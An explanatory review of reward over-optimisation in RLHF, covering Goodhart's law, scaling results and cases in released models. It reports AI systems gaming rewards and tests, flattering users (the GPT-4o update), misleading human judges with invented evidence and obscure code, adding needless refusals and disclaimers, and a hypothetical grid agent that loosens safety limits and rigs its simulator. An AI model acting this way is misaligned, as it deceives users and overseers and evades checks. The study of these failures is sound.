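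In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the experiment to creative writing, using a newer kind of reward model that reads two stories and writes which is better. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's choices. The policies repeatedly wrote new pairs of stories and were trained with DPO on the smaller judges' verdicts.

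The clearest fall came in a run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters and the judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding. The policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's stories to the final policy's about 85 per cent of the time. Other runs hardly declined. Across eight combinations of policy and judge size, the average loss between the peak and the end was 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict. Some policies were still at their best when training stopped, so any peak would have come after the roughly 460 steps recorded.

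Larger judges gave better results here too. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, increasing the verdict-only judge from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak rating from 1488 to 1719 (on a separate scale that covers all the runs). But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor predictor of the policy's peak rating. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on pairs of human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, yet they produced policies with lower peaks in seven of eight combinations. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss withstand optimisation equally well. The newer result suggests that this may not hold across different kinds of judge.

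Policy size also seemed to matter more than it had in 2022. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and a 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, while the smaller policies peaked near the end of training. However, Raychev and colleagues compared peaks by training steps, and Gao and colleagues had compared them by KL divergence. A policy that moves further at each step would peak after fewer steps even if the KL divergence at its peak were the same.

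*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment with a different standard of quality, in which a model was trained to answer legal questions and judged on whether its answers were correct. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On 320 other questions, the model after the full training run got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrongly. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

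Accuracy did not improve before it fell at these checkpoints, and optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who identified conditions under which the true reward improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. For example, a proxy that adds 5 to every gold score still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n selects the same answer as it would using the gold scores.

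Recent evidence from human ratings covers only the very start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proved that for small movements the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

gain = A√KL + B × KL

This has the same form as the best-of-n law, with A in place of a and B in place of −b. A is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy and human ratings, and the standard deviation of the human ratings. If that standard deviation is 1 and the correlation is 0.7, A is about 1. Any proxy that agrees reasonably well with people should therefore produce the initial rise with √KL.

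Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from some of the items in several collections of rated summaries, translations and stories. The formula predicted the gains on the remaining items better than A alone did. But they tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.1, and even best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19. A negative B in that range means the gain is starting to level off, which is not enough to predict a later fall.

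### What a gold reward model leaves out

A gold reward model measures how far the policy has departed from labellers' choices, or from a model's imitation of them. It can't detect a difference between those choices and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching approved, so a gold model trained on their choices would have scored the behaviour highly.

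The sponge riddle shows a smaller failure of the same kind. The gold model scored the best-of-30,000 answer, "a pothole", at 0.55 and the correct answer, "a sponge", at only 0.48.

People's choices can also be a poor record of their preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. A rater may have no real preference about a greeting or a routine fact but pick a number anyway, and the reward model then learns from that number as if it reflected a preference. Lambert also notes that labellers work in a controlled setting, unlike the people who later use the model.

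*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the underlying problem as compression. People care about truth, tone, safety and much else, but a reward model reduces all of this to a single number. Very different answers can therefore receive the same score. For example, a valid proof may score the same as an invented argument that looks like one. A gold reward model also returns one number, so it may miss some of the same differences that the proxy misses.

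The synthetic setup is also more consistent than real feedback, because Gao and colleagues' gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, whereas people disagree with one another and with themselves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested such noise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They made the preferences random enough to reverse about a third of the labels. The best gold reward that best-of-n could reach still rose with the number of comparisons in much the same way as without the noise, though the fit was slightly looser. Random disagreement may therefore be less of a problem than errors that many labellers share.

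The gold and proxy models can also be too similar. In the 2022 experiments, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could prevent the results from applying to real feedback. If both models make the same mistake, optimisation can exploit it without lowering the gold score, so over-optimisation looks milder than it is.

The creative-writing experiment has a similar weakness, which Raychev and colleagues discuss. Their gold judge and all the smaller judges were Qwen3 models, and the gold judge gave only verdicts, as did the judges that performed best. A different, larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of run and preferred those from the verdict-only runs in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm their advantage. In one verdict-only run, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point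 began with the same line. A person reading several of these stories would notice the repetition at once, but the gold judge could not penalise it because it compared only two stories at a time.

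## Why does a better score come to mean a worse answer?

Optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't necessarily make answers worse. If the model's errors were purely random, heavy optimisation would improve answers less than the scores suggest, but it wouldn't cause the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Whether gold reward falls depends on which answers the errors favour and how large the errors can get.

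*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a score and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. All four can occur with answer length. Suppose labellers usually prefer longer answers because these contain more useful detail, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

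### Errors that only shrink the gain

An answer can be long because it is detailed or because it is wordy. If longer answers score higher, the highest-scoring answer is probably both, so it tends to be worse than its score suggests. This is called regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

To calculate its size, write the proxy score as X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is an independent error, both normally distributed. The best estimate of X from the score is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of X with the score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is just Var(X), because the error is unrelated to X, and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). Counting both gains from the average answer, this gives

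expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the errors have the same variance as the gold reward, the average gold gain is half the proxy gain. In standard deviations of the gold reward, best-of-10 sampling raises the proxy by 2.18 and the gold reward by 1.09 on average, while best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. The gap widens with more samples, but the gold reward keeps rising. Even if the errors had 99 times the variance of the gold reward, the gold gain would be a hundredth of the proxy gain.

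Regressional Goodhart alone therefore never makes the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that their curves must involve another mechanism, or errors that break the formula's assumptions. But they think regressional Goodhart explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward even at the start.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Halving every score would make the forecasts right, but the same answer would still rank first. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 3 with a ratio of 0.5 implies an expected gain of 1.5, while a score of 2 with a ratio of 0.8 implies a gain of 1.6.

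### Outside the range of the training data

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose the labellers saw only answers of up to 200 words, and the gold reward for an answer of x hundred words is x − 0.1x². A reward model might learn the simpler rule 0.8x, which is never wrong by more than 0.1 in that range.

| Words | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
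|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The gold reward peaks at 500 words and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Testing the reward model on more answers of up to 200 words would hardly reveal the problem.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency" and distinguish it from a "change in regime", in which the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, writers might add new facts up to 500 words and then only repeat themselves. A reward model that had learned the relationship perfectly for shorter answers would still be wrong about longer ones.

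Answer length can give rise to causal Goodhart. Useful detail makes an answer both longer and better, but a policy can also raise the score by padding its answers without adding any detail. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for cases where someone intervenes to change how the results come about. Best-of-n sampling doesn't do this, and the gold reward fell there too, so causal Goodhart can't be the whole explanation.

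Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the developer's. If a developer pays people by the word to write example answers, the writers have a reason to pad their answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call such results "cobra effects", after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A model with aims of its own could also exploit a known preference for length, perhaps by hiding a flaw deep in a long answer. The other mechanisms can explain the measured falls without assuming conflicting aims.

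### Rare errors that are very large

Random errors can undo the gains from optimisation if a few of them are large enough. Suppose the gold reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000. The other answer contains a trick, such as enormous length, that adds 10 to its score whatever its quality. A developer keeps only the answers that score above some threshold:

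| Threshold | Average gold reward of the answers kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |

At a threshold of 4, almost every answer that passes does so because of the trick, so the average quality is close to the starting policy's. Thresholds above 10 would raise quality again, because only the better answers with the trick would pass. Quality does not recover in this way if the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A higher score is then more likely to come from a larger error than from a better answer.

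Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of the gold reward and have a much heavier tail, the average gold reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic", although the result is no worse than not optimising. If the errors and the gold reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty is weakened.

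El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that normally distributed errors in the score have only a weak effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

A KL penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so the starting policy produces an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that produces one once in every 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 15, because errors above a million average 1.5 million. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0003, and its average quality barely changes. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation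 of 1, raising the average error by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors allow such policies whether or not the errors are independent of the gold reward, but note that training may not find them.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. A search for token sequences with extreme scores reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The scores for random token strings were harder to interpret, but overall the evidence suggested light tails.

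If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, though, theory predicts no over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is the assumption that fails, and give an example in which the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. A reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet answers that score above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74, and answers that score above 4 have one of only 0.32, because most of the top scores belong to mediocre answers with lucky errors. (The paper says the average goes to 0 as the threshold rises. In fact it eventually climbs towards 1, the best a mediocre answer can be.)

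Another possibility they raise is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors in 2022 and the open ones they tested don't.

### When the worst answer has the highest score

Selecting for high scores can't push the average gold reward below its starting value if the errors are independent of quality, because a better answer always has a better chance of passing. For the result to be worse than the starting policy, the errors have to favour bad answers. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows how this can happen with only three possible answers to a prompt:

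| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 0.6 times an answer's acceptability, which is the probability that the user finds it acceptable, plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, which could be length. The worst answer has so much of the irrelevant feature that it gets the highest score. The starting policy gives that answer so rarely that the proxy looks excellent at first, with a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability across the policy's answers.

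Gans gives the average acceptability at the start, 0.743, and its limit as β, the strength of the KL penalty, approaches zero, 0.4. The formula for the best policy under that penalty gives the values in between:

| β | Probability of answer 3 | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
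| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Training first replaces answer 2 with answer 1, which raises both the proxy reward and the acceptability. Once answer 2 has almost disappeared, training can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing answer 1 with answer 3. That adds at most 0.02 to the proxy reward but more than halves the acceptability.

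Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain such turns geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy is then a point in a convex polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. The proxy reward and the gold reward each increase steadily in their own fixed direction across this shape. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both rewards.

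Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can't go any further in that direction. It can still raise the proxy reward by moving along the face, but this may lower the gold reward. With three answers, the polytope is a triangle with one answer at each corner. In Gans's example, the policy first moves towards the edge where answer 2 has zero probability, then along that edge towards answer 3. Similarly, a policy rewarded for length can add useful facts until it runs out of them, and then it can only add padding.

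The geometric account assumes that training always follows the steepest path up the proxy reward. Real training methods only approximate this, so the account is better at explaining why the true reward can fall than at predicting when it will.

### Could a proxy be safe to optimise?

A developer might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the gold reward but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the gold reward. An unhackable proxy may miss some differences between policies, but it never reverses the gold reward's ranking.

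They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth twice as much to the owner.

Safety is much harder to achieve when policies choose answers at random, as language models do. Suppose answers A, B and C have gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy gives A a reward of 1 and the others 0. The proxy never reverses the order of two single answers. But a policy that gives A 10 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent has a higher average proxy reward than a policy that always gives B (0.1 against 0), even though its average gold reward is lower (0.1 against 0.5).

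Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If all stochastic policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must rank them exactly as the gold reward does, unless one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. This remains true if only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies without copying the gold reward's ranking exactly. A strictly simpler proxy, which differs from the gold reward only by ignoring some of its distinctions, exists only under further conditions.

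Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. In the example with answers A, B and C, fully optimising the hackable proxy leads to always giving A, the best answer. The researchers also admit that their definition is arguably too strict, and their proofs cover environments with a finite number of situations and actions.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a less strict definition of hackability by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the gold reward under some reference policy, and counts the proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower gold reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the A, B and C proxy is not hackable if the reference policy gives all three answers equally often. Gans's proxy is hackable despite its correlation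 of 0.88, because acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

These results take the reward model's errors as given. A developer can reduce the errors by collecting more comparisons, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how much this helps. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one: the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

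√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows between the new policy and the starting one.

In their mathematical model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone who doesn't know the rewards chooses M pairs of answers for comparison. No policy can then gain more than

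σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from the KL budget rests on a standard inequality. For any function f of the answer, the new policy's average of f is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of exp(f). Take f to be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. For normally distributed rewards, the logarithm is t²σ²/2. If Δ is the gain in average reward, then

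t × Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This agrees with the measurements of Gao and colleagues, in which gold reward at first rose with the square root of KL divergence.

The limit from the comparisons comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain. Even with perfect knowledge of the compared answers, a policy can do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM answers. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, which gives the second limit except for the added 1. The 1 covers prompts that none of the compared answers suit.

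Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and the amount of data are both large. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Beyond that budget the formula levels off, so it describes how much improvement the data can support but doesn't predict that answers then get worse.

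To test the law, the researchers had a fixed policy write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and their gold model compared the answers in 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then used each proxy for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached.

For ten proxies of the smallest size (0.6 billion parameters), a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. But a line in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so this comparison can't establish the exact form of the law. With the larger proxies, √log M did significantly better than log M when the labels had no random noise. With noisy labels, the law explained between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent, which is less than the 97 to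 99 per cent given in the abstract.

Either form implies very slow progress. As the number of comparisons, M, grows from 600 to 300,000, ln M rises from 6.40 to 12.61 and √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons therefore raises √(ln M) by only about 40 per cent. Raising it by about 40 per cent again would require squaring the number of comparisons, to 90 billion. The gold reward may grow by a different percentage, because the fitted line doesn't have to pass through zero.

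The law might be too pessimistic for a developer who chooses comparisons well. The proof assumes that nobody uses earlier results to decide which answers to compare next, and that each answer's reward is independent of the others. A real reward model can learn from one helpful answer what makes similar answers helpful. The experiment included this kind of learning, and the law still fitted. But Aouad and colleagues have not tested the law with human judges or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

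### When could the result be catastrophic?

An agent that acts in the world could do far more damage by optimising a wrong score than a chatbot that pads its answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a very capable coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The score improves, but the risk of a large blackout grows.

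Marklund and colleagues study what they call "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on outcomes. They compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One follows a random policy and is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The other understands the world and fully optimises a random reward, so it may rearrange everything to maximise that reward. They call a result catastrophic if its value to people falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two agents' results.

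Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a reward must contain for the result to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / A

A is the attainability, the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. D is a KL divergence that grows as the value of optimising a random reward approaches zero. Dividing by A matters because the best outcome may turn out to be impossible. The agent then needs a second choice, a third and so on, and the reward has to rank all of them correctly.

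If the threshold is 0.5 and a random reward leads to a value of about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, the reward must contain at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so people would have to make more than two billion comparisons. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes. Pretraining uses far more text than that, and the text also contains a lot of information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

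The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad says nothing about the next.
- How good an outcome is has no connection with whether the agent can bring it about.
- The developer fixes the reward in advance, and the agent then maximises it completely, with full knowledge of its environment.

A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but the groups are still independent. Attainability is now measured for a whole group, which could make the requirement much smaller. If the agent can almost always reach some outcome in a broad group, such as "the grid keeps running safely", A is close to 1. Marklund and colleagues argue that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to help enough, but their argument assumes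 that every outcome in a group is possible in exactly the same circumstances. I find that hard to accept for broad groups, where one outcome may be possible when another isn't.

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", concerns limited optimisation. For any limit on how much information a proxy can contain, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a strength of optimisation that give a better expected result than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes and, in some cases, that policies which looked equally good in advance really differ. The theorem fits the initial rise in gold reward, but a developer can't use it to work out how much optimisation is safe.

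The theorems also don't directly describe most current language models. Developers usually stop training long before a model fully maximises its reward, then release it with fixed parameters. The released model no longer explicitly optimises the reward, although some researchers worry that it could behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe.

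## What does over-optimisation look like in models that people use?

A company that has released a model usually lacks the gold reward that a laboratory researcher can plot against the proxy. It starts from user complaints or a recurring odd behaviour and must work out whether a reward caused the problem. The best test would be to train the model again without the suspected reward. If that isn't possible, developers can compare the model before and after training with that reward, or check whether the reward gives higher scores to answers that show the behaviour.

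### Padded answers and needless refusals

Padding is one of the older examples. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues optimised a model against a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The answers became longer and worse. Because the experimenters optimised against the reward model directly, the training almost certainly caused the padding. But the reward model may have correctly predicted what voters preferred. Wen and colleagues also cite research in which people tended to approve flawed answers if they were wordy.

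Needless refusals are harder to attribute to over-optimising a reward. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its 2025 safety report on the model, describes how earlier models were trained to refuse when they judged a user's intention unacceptable. A question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas could come from a worried parent or a poisoner, so a model that must either help fully or refuse will turn some parents away. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, and in controlled comparisons it was substantially more helpful. This suggests that the goal of the older training was too crude, which is a different problem from over-optimising a reasonable goal.

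### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI explained this in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

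OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

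A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal from users scores them at 0.2 and 0.8. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.64. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, so training favours it even though the primary signal is as accurate as before.

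OpenAI's tests before the release gave little warning. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

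The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because one of the things it measured was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to get good ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would probably do well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

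OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even small updates, since it had not announced the one in April. In the first post, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

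There is good but incomplete evidence that the new reward contributed. OpenAI knows what it changed, and the behaviour appeared with the change. However, it changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

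People's own preferences probably contributed to the problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) attributes sycophancy in AI assistants partly to human judgements that favour sycophantic answers. If people prefer flattery when they choose between answers, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward flattery too.

### Persuading the judges

A wrong answer that sounds right is more dangerous than flattery, which is easy to notice, because the people who check the model may approve it. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this more likely. They used two tasks with known answers so they could check whether the judges were right.

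In the first task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

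The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One was a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests.

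The table gives the judges' results in per cent. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning.

| Training reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
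| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After training, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, although the models were hardly more accurate. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because on the programming task the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Models trained on the true answers instead became more accurate and misled people far less often.

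The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so judges relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program that passed the judge's tests passed 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's attempt passed 58 per cent but failed the judge's first test.

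In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the reading experiment. The training program had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In at least 86 per cent of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. The model usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, so training could only make the model's arguments sound more convincing.

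The three researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

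Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies also have to shorten their training text, and said they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Such situations do occur, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

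The reading results are therefore evidence about a judge who can't check the facts, and they probably overstate what ordinary RLHF does. The programming result has held up better. The critics found that the training program had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. However, they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat either experiment with human judges.

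### Goblins, calculators and disclaimers

The most thoroughly traced case of 2026 involved ChatGPT's use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for sounding "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per answer in all the others.

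OpenAI also considered whether the creature words came from an internet trend or from the instructions for the Nerdy personality. A trend should have affected all the personalities more evenly. The instructions, which called for "playful use of language", explained part of the quirkiness. To test the reward itself, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

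The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by almost the same proportion. Imitation probably contributed, because OpenAI had reused the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in its fine-tuning data, and the model mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. An error in one model's reward can therefore affect a later model that is trained to imitate the first model's answers.

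Another habit appeared in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI has published less about the cause of this one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, classify it as reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it by having the new model continue real conversations from an earlier one. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2, or about once in 2,800 turns. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. The habit therefore survived into a later model, but these frequencies don't show which reward produced it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 includes a test for this behaviour.

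Anthropic caught a similar problem during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. A reward meant to encourage honesty had led the model to add too many disclaimers and caveats. The model had also begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because other training tasks had one. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed. The link to training is fairly direct here, since the habits developed during those three days. The disclaimers also closely resemble padding.

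### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

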